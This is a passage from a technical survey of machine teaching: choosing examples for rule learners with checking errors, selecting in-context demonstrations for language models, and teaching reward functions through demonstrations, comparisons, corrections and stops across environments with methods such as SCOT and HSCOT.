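TIE always finds a smallest teaching set if some weights reproduce the expert's choices without ties. But its last step is another set cover problem, and Bharti and colleagues prove that finding a smallest teaching set is NP-hard for this learner too. A fast version uses the same simple approximation as before. With A available actions, its teaching set is at most about log(A − 1) times the size of the smallest one.

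In a second experiment, the states are the numbers from 2 to n, with a geometry in which demonstrating a number also covers all its factors. The expert therefore has to demonstrate exactly the numbers that are not factors of a larger one in the range. When n is 44, these are the 22 numbers from 23 to 44, about half the states. The fast version of TIE found the smallest set for all 12 values of n tested, but here that set saves few demonstrations. A small set covers more states when difficult choices more often imply the easier ones.

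The teacher must also know which features the learner uses. If the learner took a diamond's color into account as well, two demonstrations chosen without regard to color could leave it free to pick by color on other boards. TIE has to go through every state, which is feasible for 15,624 boards but not for all the requests people might type.

### Learners that make mistakes in checking rules

The learners discussed so far can always tell whether a rule fits an example. Telle and colleagues study learners that sometimes get this wrong. The error rate γ(c, x) is the probability that the learner misjudges which response rule c gives to input x. It varies with both the rule and the input. For example, most people can tell at once whether a long number is even but not whether it is prime.

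A teacher who knows a learner's error rates can choose examples that the learner is likely to judge correctly. Suppose the target rule is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". The number 27 would do this in principle, because it ends in 7 and isn't prime. But if the learner has a 10 percent chance of mistaking 27 for a prime, it will sometimes keep the wrong rule. The number 13, shown as an example that doesn't belong, is better if the learner has only a 1 percent chance of misjudging whether it is prime.

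No set of examples can guarantee success with such a learner, so Telle and colleagues replace the exact teaching set with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) one. Write L(S) for the rule the learner picks after seeing the examples S, and c* for the target rule. S is a PAC teaching set if

P[sim(L(S), c*) ≥ q] ≥ p,

where sim is the share of inputs on which two rules give the same response. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.98, for instance, the learner has to pick a rule that agrees with the target on 98 percent of inputs at least 95 times out of 100. A second version of the definition also counts the mistakes the learner will make when it applies the rule itself.

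These errors are especially harmful to a learner that discards a rule after one apparent conflict, since a single mistake can eliminate the target. A more prudent learner counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks the rule with the highest count. In a small case with two rules and two examples, the learner misjudges the first example 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, whichever rule it is checking. A learner that made no errors could identify the target from either example alone. For the prudent learner, the probability that the target has the highest count, with no tie, is 0.81 with the first example alone, 0.64 with the second alone, and 0.89 with both. For the learner that discards rules, adding the second example to the first lowers the probability that only the target survives from 0.81 to 0.71. Telle and colleagues prove that more examples never hurt the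 prudent learner if its error rates are below one half and don't depend on the rule.

They tested these ideas on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, set to reason as little as possible. The five rules were "multiples of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the inputs were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. To measure error rates, they asked the model 20 times for each pair of k and a number whether k divides the number. To measure teaching, they took the numbers that only one of the five values of k divides and asked the model 100 times which one it was.

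Numbers with low error rates were reliable examples. With these as examples, the model failed to identify the rule in fewer than 10 percent of trials, and often in none. Many other numbers led to failure in more than half of the trials, and some in all of them. A simple selection method picked small, easy numbers, such as 10 for multiples of 5, 14 for multiples of 7 and 34 for multiples of 17, and the model failed in at most 2 percent of trials with any of its picks. Some numbers with high error rates also worked well, perhaps because the model recognized a multiple of 5 and never had to check the other four.

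The model did much worse when it had to combine two examples. Telle and colleagues paired a number that fits at least two rules with one that rules out all but the target. For example, 35 is a multiple of both 5 and 7, and showing that 119 does not belong rules out multiples of 7. The model failed on this pair in 77 percent of trials, and on the pairs chosen for the other rules in 39 to 100 percent. Low error rates were still associated with fewer failures, but more weakly, so choosing examples that are easy to check helps little when a learner struggles to combine them.

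The experiment is a narrow test of teaching because the prompt listed the five possible rules and asked about divisors directly. Stronger models check these rules almost perfectly, so the results are also weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiment does show that a teacher can measure a model's errors from outside and use them to choose examples without knowing how the model learns.

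### When to move examples away from the boundary

In the divisor experiment, the errors depended on how hard the arithmetic was. For other rules, a learner is most likely to misjudge inputs near the boundary. Telle and colleagues illustrate this with rules that accept points inside a circle. To rule out a wrong circle, the teacher needs a point that is inside either the correct circle or the wrong one, but not both. The point should also be far enough from the wrong circle's edge for the learner to place it correctly. As the area where the learner is unsure widens, fewer points meet these conditions and the teacher needs more examples.

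The same reasoning applies to the threshold of 620 on whole-number scores. Suppose a learner often makes mistakes when a score lies within 10 points of the threshold it is checking. The pair 619 and 620 is then a poor choice because the learner may wrongly conclude that the target rule doesn't fit. With 600 answered and 640 refused, it will judge the target correctly, but other thresholds will also seem to fit, including some that the learner keeps by mistake. All of them lie within 30 points of 620, so they agree with the target on at least 97 percent of scores. If q is 0.97, the wider pair is a PAC teaching set. However, the disagreements fall on the scores nearest the boundary, which boundary examples are meant to settle. A similarity measure that counts all inputs equally can hide these disagreements.

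A learner that puts its cut-off midway between the examples avoids this problem, as long as the wider pair is still symmetric. People seem to be more like this second kind of learner, judging by *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, by Patil, Zhu and colleagues. In their study, people sorted lines into two categories by length. The categories overlapped, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time. The researchers modeled a learner that compares each new line with remembered examples. One version had unlimited memory, and another had a limited ability to retrieve examples. They then calculated the error after different sets of 20 training lines.

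| Training lines | Error with limited retrieval | Error with unlimited retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outward from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

With unlimited retrieval, all three symmetric sets are equally good. With limited retrieval, lines near the boundary are worse than random ones, because the learner confuses examples from the two categories when it recalls them. Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people, each on one of the four sets, and found that people learned best from examples chosen for the learner with limited retrieval.

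This is good evidence that people can learn a boundary better from clear cases, though only for one simple feature and 20 training trials. The spread-out lines may be the safest choice for a teacher who doesn't know what kind of learner she has, because the limited learner did less than two percentage points worse with them and they still include examples near the boundary.

### Examples in a prompt

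A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Developers usually don't know the procedure the model follows, so they tend to choose examples by trial and error. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit et al., 2025) treats every candidate set of examples as an option to test on the model. Its method keeps a shortlist of promising sets and tests one per round, which takes 87 percent fewer calls to the model than the best earlier methods without reducing performance. A search like this finds examples that work on the test questions, but it doesn't show what rule the model has learned from them.

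*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) shows how large that uncertainty can be. Several parties shared a public rule, and each had private exceptions to it. A frontier model that received the public rule and each party's records decided 347 of 360 new boundary cases correctly. In two calls with identical input, the model gave the same answers to the test cases but stated rules that disagreed on 450 valid inputs. In another part of the experiment, two smaller models had to write a party's exceptions as changes to a decision network. Both left out the same term, which caused 1,575 errors. Their versions fit every record, so checking against the records could not reveal the mistake.

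Some of this ambiguity comes from what a prompt leaves unsaid. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) calculates how many labeled comparisons it takes to teach an ordering in which some items may be unranked relative to each other. Suppose the items are ten principles and the examples say which takes priority over which. If the principles form a complete ranking, nine comparisons between neighbors are enough, since the rest follow. If no principle takes priority over any other, the teacher needs 90 examples, because she has to rule out both directions for each of the 45 pairs. "Refuse nothing" took many examples to teach for the same reason.

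Ansari and colleagues find that with four items, knowing 11 of the 12 possible comparisons still leaves the last one undetermined 45 percent of the time, averaged over all possible orderings. These results concern what the examples logically imply, and a model that recognizes the items may fill the gaps from its training. The extra examples become unnecessary if the learner treats a pair as unranked whenever the prompt doesn't mention it and its ranking doesn't follow from the other pairs. For the ten unranked principles, one sentence saying that the list of priorities is complete could then replace all 90 examples.

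## Demonstrations that convey a reward function

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner tries to work out why an expert acted as they did, which copying the actions would not require. It infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, under which the expert's actions are the best available. It then plans its own actions to maximize that score, so it can act sensibly in situations where it never saw the expert.

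Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. Someone who doesn't know these numbers sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, and infers that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Elsewhere, the detour would take four extra steps and the robot drives straight through the mud, so the penalty for mud is at most as large as the penalty for four steps. The two demonstrations work like a contrast pair because changing the length of the detour changes the robot's response.

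### Different rewards, same behavior

Doubling both of the robot's penalties would not change any of its choices. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score fits any demonstration, because it makes every action equally good. Infinitely many reward functions therefore explain any behavior, and no set of demonstrations can reduce them to one.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the teacher an easier goal. The version space may still contain many reward functions, as long as they all lead to the expert's behavior. The behavioral equivalence class of a behavior is the set of reward functions under which that behavior is best.

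Their learner describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and scores it as w · φ(s), where the weights w are unknown. A reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted total of each feature that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual. When the learner sees the expert choose a in s, it infers that

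w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every other action b.

The inequalities for behavior cloning looked similar, but their features described only the action itself. Here the features add up everything that follows the action, so a single turn can tell us about a cell several steps away.

### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
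| Top | exit (white) | grey | white |
| Bottom | white | white | white |

The learner can move up, down, left or right until it reaches the exit. Each white cell scores w₀, the grey cell scores w₁, and γ is 0.9. The expert always avoids the grey cell, even from the top right corner, where this means going through all three cells of the bottom row. That route is at least as good as the direct one if

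w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The expert's behavior also requires w₀ ≤ 0, because otherwise wandering around would pay better than leaving. Every other inequality follows from these two. In words, white cells cost something or nothing, and the grey cell costs at least 2.539 times as much as a white one.

Suppose the learner sees the expert start in the bottom right corner, walk left along the bottom row and go up to the exit. From the bottom middle cell, the expert could have gone through the grey cell in the same number of steps. The learner infers that grey is no better than white, but can't tell whether it is worse. If the learner assumes they are equally good, it will walk straight through the grey cell when it starts in the top right corner.

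A demonstration that starts in the top right corner prevents this mistake. The expert takes a longer route to avoid grey, which supplies the inequality with 2.539, and the rest of the walk supplies the other inequality, so this single demonstration is a teaching set.

The learner still can't determine whether the penalty for grey is 3 or 10 times the penalty for white. The difference has no effect in this grid, but it would in one where the detour passed through five white cells, because that detour is worth taking only if the grey penalty is at least 3.79 times the white one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method to several environments for this kind of reason.

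### How SCOT chooses demonstrations

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), finds such demonstrations in five steps.

1. It computes the expert's best actions from the true reward function, and from them the feature totals μ.
2. It lists the inequalities for every state and every alternative action.
3. It removes each inequality that follows from the others, using the same kind of check as TIE, the later algorithm for behavior cloning.
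4. It simulates demonstrations from every possible starting state and records which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies.
5. It picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeats this until none are missing.

SCOT never has to simulate the learner, which makes it fast.

According to Brown and Niekum, any weights that satisfy all the inequalities lead to behavior as good as the expert's, unless they give every state the same score. Weights on the edge of the set can also fail, because they can create ties. In the six-cell grid, w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1 satisfy both inequalities, but white cells then carry no penalty, so the learner has no reason to leave. Bharti and colleagues rule out such ties by using strict inequalities.

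Brown and Niekum also state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. That factor, about 63 percent, applies to a related problem in which the teacher can show only k demonstrations. Greedy selection then covers at least 63 percent as many inequalities as the best k demonstrations would. When the teacher has to cover every inequality, greedy selection has only the usual logarithmic guarantee on the size of the set. If no demonstration supplies more than m inequalities, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times as large as the smallest one. For single moves with four possible directions, m is 3 and the factor is 1.83. Longer demonstrations can supply more inequalities, so their factor can be higher.

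The 63 percent figure is also a poor measure of how the learner will behave. The walk from the bottom right corner supplies one of the two inequalities in the six-cell grid, and a learner that saw only this walk could still take the wrong route from the top right.

### Small volumes and fixed boundaries

In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes proposed a different method, which measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the version space, the set of reward weights that fit the demonstrations so far. To estimate this volume, the method draws random weights between −1 and 1 and calculates the share that fit. It then adds whichever demonstration lowers this share the most, and stops once the share is small enough. In Brown and Niekum's tests, it stopped when no further demonstration lowered the share.

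The comparison of methods used 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features, and single moves as demonstrations. The loss in the table is the reward the learner misses by not acting like the expert.

| Method | Moves shown | Loss | Cells with a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% |
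| Random moves by the expert | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% |

SCOT took about a second per grid, while the volume method took between 9 minutes and almost 3 hours. Without the step that removes redundant inequalities, SCOT needed 67 moves to reach the same accuracy.

The volume method fails because the remaining weights can fill a small volume and still lead to different behavior. In the six-cell grid, the uninformative walk from the bottom right leaves 12.5 percent of all weights between −1 and 1, and the walk from the top right leaves 4.9 percent. A teacher who stops at 15 percent could therefore accept the first walk, although it doesn't settle which route to take from the top right. If the threshold is 1 percent, the teacher will never finish, because the 4.9 percent that remain all lead to the right behavior.

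Estimating the volume causes further errors. With many features, the fitting weights can occupy so little of the space that no random sample lands among them, and the method stops too early. Ties cause a worse problem. If two moves are equally good and the expert demonstrates both, the two inequalities force an exact equality between weights. The fitting weights then lie on a flat slice, which has no volume even if it contains very different reward functions. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, the method reports no remaining uncertainty although the learner has seen nothing about how two of the colors compare.

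Random moves did surprisingly well. The learner ended up with a wrong move in about 8 of the 81 cells but lost almost no reward, presumably because most of these moves were nearly as good as the right ones. SCOT's advantage over random moves is therefore small if only the total reward matters, but large if the teacher also wants the right move in cells where the difference is slight.

No learner can do better by asking questions than with an optimal teacher, so Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for three ways a learner can choose its own questions. On 100 random grids, asking about states where a mistake might lose a lot of reward worked best, and the results came close to SCOT's. Asking about states where the learner was least sure of the expert's action was eventually no better than asking at random.

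### People as learners

SCOT assumes that the learner infers every inequality each demonstration implies. People probably don't consider every move the expert could have made. Lee and colleagues therefore had a robot choose the demonstrations that differed most from what a person would expect after seeing the previous ones. For someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud, the best next demonstration is one where it drives through mud.

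They tested this with 216 people, who watched demonstrations in three simple settings and then predicted the robot's best route in new ones. On hard test questions, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations were right 44 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who had seen demonstrations chosen by the standard inequalities. On easy questions, the people who had seen the surprising demonstrations did worse, at 83 percent compared with 90, and there was no significant difference overall. Both sets of demonstrations narrowed the weights equally, so a perfect IRL learner would have learned equally well from either.

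How easy a demonstration is to follow also matters. An earlier study, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), found that people did better when the method favored simple demonstrations and visible patterns. Researchers still use the inequalities as a starting point for teaching people, as in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026).

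### Learners that know they are being taught

A learner can also infer more than the inequalities. If it knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations, it can draw conclusions from what she left out, as the clerk did who assumed that the teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. Brown and Niekum build this into Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), which judges a reward function R by how well it explains the demonstrations D:

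P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × (probability of the expert's actions under R).

The gap compares how informative D is about R with how informative SCOT's choice of the same number of demonstrations would be. A large gap counts against R, because a good teacher with that reward function would have shown different demonstrations. The number λ represents how strongly the learner believes it has such a teacher. When λ is 0, only the second factor remains, and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

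In one example, the learner sees a single walk along a row of orange, white and black cells. Several behaviors are consistent with this walk, and ordinary Bayesian IRL rates them equally. BIO-IRL favors the behavior that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white, because a teacher who always preferred black would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right.

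BIO-IRL also learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL in a task that required putting a ball into one of four bins. But SCOT had chosen those demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as the learner expected. Another teacher's demonstrations can mislead BIO-IRL even when they are correct. If the teacher happens to show the same thing twice, the learner may infer that there was nothing else to convey.

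People change their behavior when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) found this in two experiments, and also found that even ordinary IRL algorithms learned better from people who were trying to teach. But the learner may not know whether a person is teaching or just doing the task.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the risk with a robot that has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses grass or pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone on the pavement. If it initially thought grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and it assumes that the person is just walking, it puts the chance that grass is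 forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it is certain that grass is forbidden. When grass is allowed and the person is just walking, a robot that assumes teaching will reach this false certainty half the time.

A literal learner assumes that people are just doing the task, and a pedagogic learner assumes that they are teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that when both assumptions are wrong, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one. A literal learner does at least as well with a person who teaches as with one who doesn't, since teaching is meant to help it. With a person who doesn't teach, it does at least as well as a pedagogic learner, since its assumption is correct.

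The proof assumes that the learner's model of people is accurate, so Milli and Dragan also used data from one of the experiments by Ho and colleagues. In it, 60 people crossed grids of tiles in three colors, each color either safe or dangerous. Some were told that another person would learn from their route. Even from these people's routes, the literal learner inferred the dangerous colors at least as well as the pedagogic one, although the difference was not significant.

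Part of the reason is that only 70 percent of the people who were supposed to teach fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A model that predicted their routes better did not help, and Milli and Dragan show that better predictions of what people do can worsen inferences about what they want. BIO-IRL's assumption is therefore safest when an algorithm, or a person known to follow one, selects the demonstrations.

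### Learners that lack the teacher's features

All these methods assume that the learner sees the features on which the reward depends. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows how even perfect demonstrations can fail when the learner doesn't see those features. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner must move left or right at every step. The best behavior is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run.

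But the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to be there as often as the expert. Going left and alternating between the first two cells matches the expert just as well, but earns −0.75 per step. The expert can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse behavior, going to the middle cell and then alternating between it and the cell on its right. This earns 0.25 per step, and if the learner does the mirror image instead, it earns −0.25. An expert who worries about the worst case should therefore not demonstrate the best behavior here.

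Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk. If the learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), and the true weights w* have length 1, then

teaching risk = the largest value of w* · v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

The teaching risk is the length of the part of w* that the learner cannot observe. If the learner matches the expert on every feature it does observe, it falls short of the expert's reward by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature totals. In the row of five cells, the risk is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner recognizes has no reward.

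New features can lower the teaching risk, but more demonstrations can't. A sensor for the rightmost cell would rule out the mirror image, which never goes there. The risk would still be 0.77, so a high risk does not always mean the learner will do badly. Haug and colleagues propose adding whichever available feature lowers the risk the most. In simulations, this worked much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that tried every feature on a simulated learner.

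A learner can also have the right features but no way to combine them. In a driving simulation in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), the expert likes to use the carpool lane, but not when police are present. A learner that only added up a score for each feature made no progress on this rule. An adaptive teacher always demonstrated the task on which the learner was furthest behind, so the teacher kept showing the carpool lane, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. When the learner's reward function also included a squared term, it could learn the rule, and the adaptive teacher taught it much faster than the random one.

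### One demonstration for several learners

A teacher who didn't know which clerk she had could show examples that worked for every clerk, but there may be no demonstration that works for every learner, because the best action can depend on who performs it. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) gives an example in which some people can hold a toothbrush and a tube of toothpaste at the same time and others can't. The two groups have the same goal but need different steps to reach it, so a demonstration that is right for one is wrong for the other.

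Melo and Lopes prove that, in general, one set of demonstrations can teach two learners only if both have the same best behavior under the true reward function. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019), they had stated that this condition was also sufficient, but in the later paper they claim only that it is necessary. Learners who differ in how their actions work or how much they discount the future can draw different conclusions from the same incomplete demonstration.

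SplitTeach shows the whole class the demonstrations that all learners need, then gives each learner the remaining demonstrations individually. In the 2019 simulations, an early version taught every learner perfectly. It needed 11 percent less demonstration than individual teaching for brushing teeth and 30 percent less for randomly generated tasks. For two ways of adding numbers, one with the carried digit written down and one with it memorized, it needed as much demonstration as individual teaching because the two methods had no steps in common. Using a single demonstration for everyone required less demonstration, but in the toothbrushing task learners lost an average of 4 or 50 percent of the achievable reward, depending on whose needs the teacher had in mind.

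## Comparisons, corrections and stops across several environments

People can convey a reward function without demonstrating anything, by saying which of two routes is better, correcting a robot's plan, or stopping the robot before it does damage. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat these as choices from a set of options. Someone who presses the stop button could have let the robot continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was at least as good. Demonstrations fit the same scheme, because the person picks one route from those they could have taken. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings.

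Larian, Lin and colleagues compare four kinds in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Write Φ(ξ) for the discounted total of each feature along a route ξ. If a person who makes no mistakes prefers route ξ⁺ to route ξ⁻, the reward weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

| Feedback | What the learner infers | Constraints from one instance |
|---|---|---|
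| Demonstration | Each move is at least as good as every alternative | Many |
| Comparison | The chosen route is at least as good as the other | 1 |
| Correction | The corrected route is at least as good as the robot's own route from the same start | 1 |
| Emergency stop | Staying put from then on is at least as good as continuing | 1 |

A demonstration of ten moves, each chosen from four directions, gives up to 30 constraints, though some may follow from others. A comparison, which is a preference pair of two routes, gives one constraint. For the delivery robot, which loses 1 point per step and 3 for mud, preferring a clean six-step route to a muddy four-step one shows only that the penalty for mud is at least the penalty for two steps (ignoring discounting).

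### Few queries and unlimited queries

Larian and colleagues drew random feedback of each kind for a small grid of white and grey cells and measured the version space, the share of possible weights that still fit the feedback. With five instances, demonstrations left the smallest version space, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

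Demonstrations do well at first because each one supplies many constraints. But every constraint compares the best route with another route, so demonstrations don't show which of two inferior routes is worse.

Comparisons can rank any two routes, so every constraint from the other kinds of feedback is also a possible comparison. Unlimited comparisons therefore can't leave more weights open than the other kinds do, and they leave fewer if at least one comparison doesn't follow from the other constraints. They can leave fewer open than corrections only when there is more than one starting point, because a correction always compares two routes from the same start. Stops are the most limited because a stop concerns only the ground along one route, so a stop on a route without mud gives no information about mud.

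In the six-cell grid from the previous section, all possible demonstrations together establish only that the penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white. A comparison can add an upper limit. Suppose the true ratio is 3. The teacher can compare the direct walk through the grey cell with a walk that takes the white detour but turns back once on the way, which adds two white cells. Both walks are worse than the best one, so no demonstration compares them. The walk through grey is better, so the learner can infer that the penalty for grey is at most 3.79 times the penalty for white. In a grid where the detour has five white cells, the learner now knows to walk through grey.

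In this example, the teacher needs only one more comparison, between the direct walk and the ordinary detour, to establish the lower limit of 2.539. These two comparisons leave 1.6 percent of all weights between −1 and 1, while all possible demonstrations together leave 4.9 percent. With randomly drawn feedback, demonstrations have an advantage at small budgets, but a teacher who picks her comparisons well may not need many.

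With random feedback, the reversal remains a theoretical result. Larian and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20, and demonstrations left the smallest version space at every budget, although comparisons had nearly caught up by 15. Results from Jeon and colleagues give some independent support for the general pattern. When their robot asked for whichever kind of feedback would be most informative, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later.

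### People who make mistakes

These results assume that people always choose the better option. In a more realistic model, they choose option c with probability proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r(c) is the option's reward and β measures how reliable they are. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that demonstrations are the most informative feedback only when β is high. When β is low, comparisons are more informative, even if people are equally unreliable at both. An unreliable demonstrator picks from a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, while a comparison can limit the choice to two informative routes.

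Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks a route that is 1 point worse than the alternative. A learner that assumes β is 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27 percent. If it assumes β is 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so this one slip almost rules out the true reward. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by making the controls slippery. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, and it helped most when the learner could choose which kind to ask for. But to estimate β, the researchers had to ask people to act on a known reward, which may not be practical elsewhere.

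### What one environment cannot reveal

Even perfect, unlimited feedback may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. Suppose the delivery robot also loses 1 point for each sloping cell. In the north yard, the muddy cells are exactly the sloping cells. The south yard has flat mud and dry slopes. The table shows the true reward for each kind of ground and another reward that the learner might infer. Both rewards also subtract 1 point per step.

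| Ground | True reward | Other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy slope (north yard) | −4 | −4 |
| Flat mud (south yard) | −3 | −1 |
| Dry slope (south yard) | −1 | −3 |

Every route in the north yard has the same score under both rewards, so no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop there can tell the two rewards apart. In the south yard, the robot has to choose between a muddy path and a sloping path of the same length. The true reward favors the sloping path, and the other reward favors the muddy one.

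Larian and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever routes in a new environment differ in a way that no combination of differences in the old one can reproduce. Let u be the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to every difference in the old environment. For any two routes in the old environment, u · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) = 0, so adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes none of the constraints. A large enough multiple, with the right sign, reverses a comparison in the new environment. For the two yards, u is (0, 1, −1), with features in the order steps, mud and slope. Adding 2u to the true weights (−1, −3, −1) gives the other reward in the table, (−1, −1, −3).

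Environments also differ in how much their demonstrations reveal about the reward. For 200 random grids of six cells, Larian and colleagues computed which reward weights fit all the best demonstrations. Some grids left only a thin wedge of weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region. In one pair of grids, every reward that fit grid 1 also fit grid 2, but not the reverse, so a teacher who can use only one should choose grid 1.

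The same problem can occur when the outcomes of actions change. Suppose that crossing a yard is equally likely to end on dry ground or in mud, and the true reward is 0 for dry ground and −4 for mud. If the learner swaps the two rewards, it still calculates the correct average of −2, so its behavior is unaffected. After heavy rain, the crossing ends in mud 90 percent of the time. The true average is now −3.6, but the learner estimates −0.4.

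In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Wherever an action's outcomes change, even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment put essentially no limit on the reward the learner expects from that action. Comparing a crossing that ended in mud with one that ended on dry ground would correct the learner's mistake. But comparisons without errors reveal only the order of outcomes, so they may not settle whether a guaranteed puddle is better than an even chance of mud.

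For cases where no more feedback is available, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that the learner choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the south yard also has a dry, level detour that is two steps longer, and each direct path crosses one cell of mud or slope. If the two rewards in the table are the only candidates, either direct path could turn out to be 2 points worse than the best choice. The detour is 1 point worse under both rewards, so it is the safest choice, although a robot that was sure of either reward would never take it. The teacher can also use worst-case loss to decide whether feedback from another environment is worth the effort.

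### Choosing environments first

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several environments with an algorithm called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true reward and every training environment, and lists all the distinct constraints that the available feedback could provide. HSCOT first chooses environments, repeatedly adding the one that provides the most missing constraints until none are missing. It then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. HSCOT follows this order because the teacher wants to minimize the number of environments first and the number of pieces of feedback second.

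Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 grids of 36 cells and on 50 small worlds in which a robot must reach a goal without touching lava. Within each group, the reward stayed the same but the layout changed. The teacher could use 40 environments, and the other 10 were held out for testing. The baseline drew the same amount of feedback at random from the training environments. Held-out regret is the average reward the learner misses in the 10 test environments.

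With HSCOT, held-out regret was zero in the grids for every kind of feedback and close to zero in the lava worlds. Random feedback left some regret in every case. HSCOT also covered every constraint on the list, while random feedback covered a small fraction of them.

Full coverage is expected, because HSCOT keeps going until it has covered every constraint on the list. The coverage figures may also exaggerate the difference between the methods. The list excludes duplicates but not constraints implied by others, so a learner could miss most of it and still behave correctly. Held-out regret is better evidence, but random feedback is a weak baseline. Larian and colleagues did not test random feedback from well-chosen environments, which would have shown how much each stage contributes.

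The next table gives the average number of environments from which each method took feedback.

| Feedback | Grids, HSCOT | Grids, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The numbers of environments are similar for most kinds of feedback, so HSCOT's advantage probably comes more from which environments and feedback it chose than from how many environments it used.

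Stops required the most lava worlds and still left some regret. In a map of all 50 lava worlds, HSCOT's average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with each other kind of feedback. But when the feedback was chosen at random, stops worked better than comparisons in these worlds. People stop the robot just before it enters the lava, which carries by far the largest penalty, so the teacher gets a boundary example without having to look for it. Comparisons of two random routes are less useful because the routes rarely differ in whether they touch lava.

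### Testing a robot with few questions

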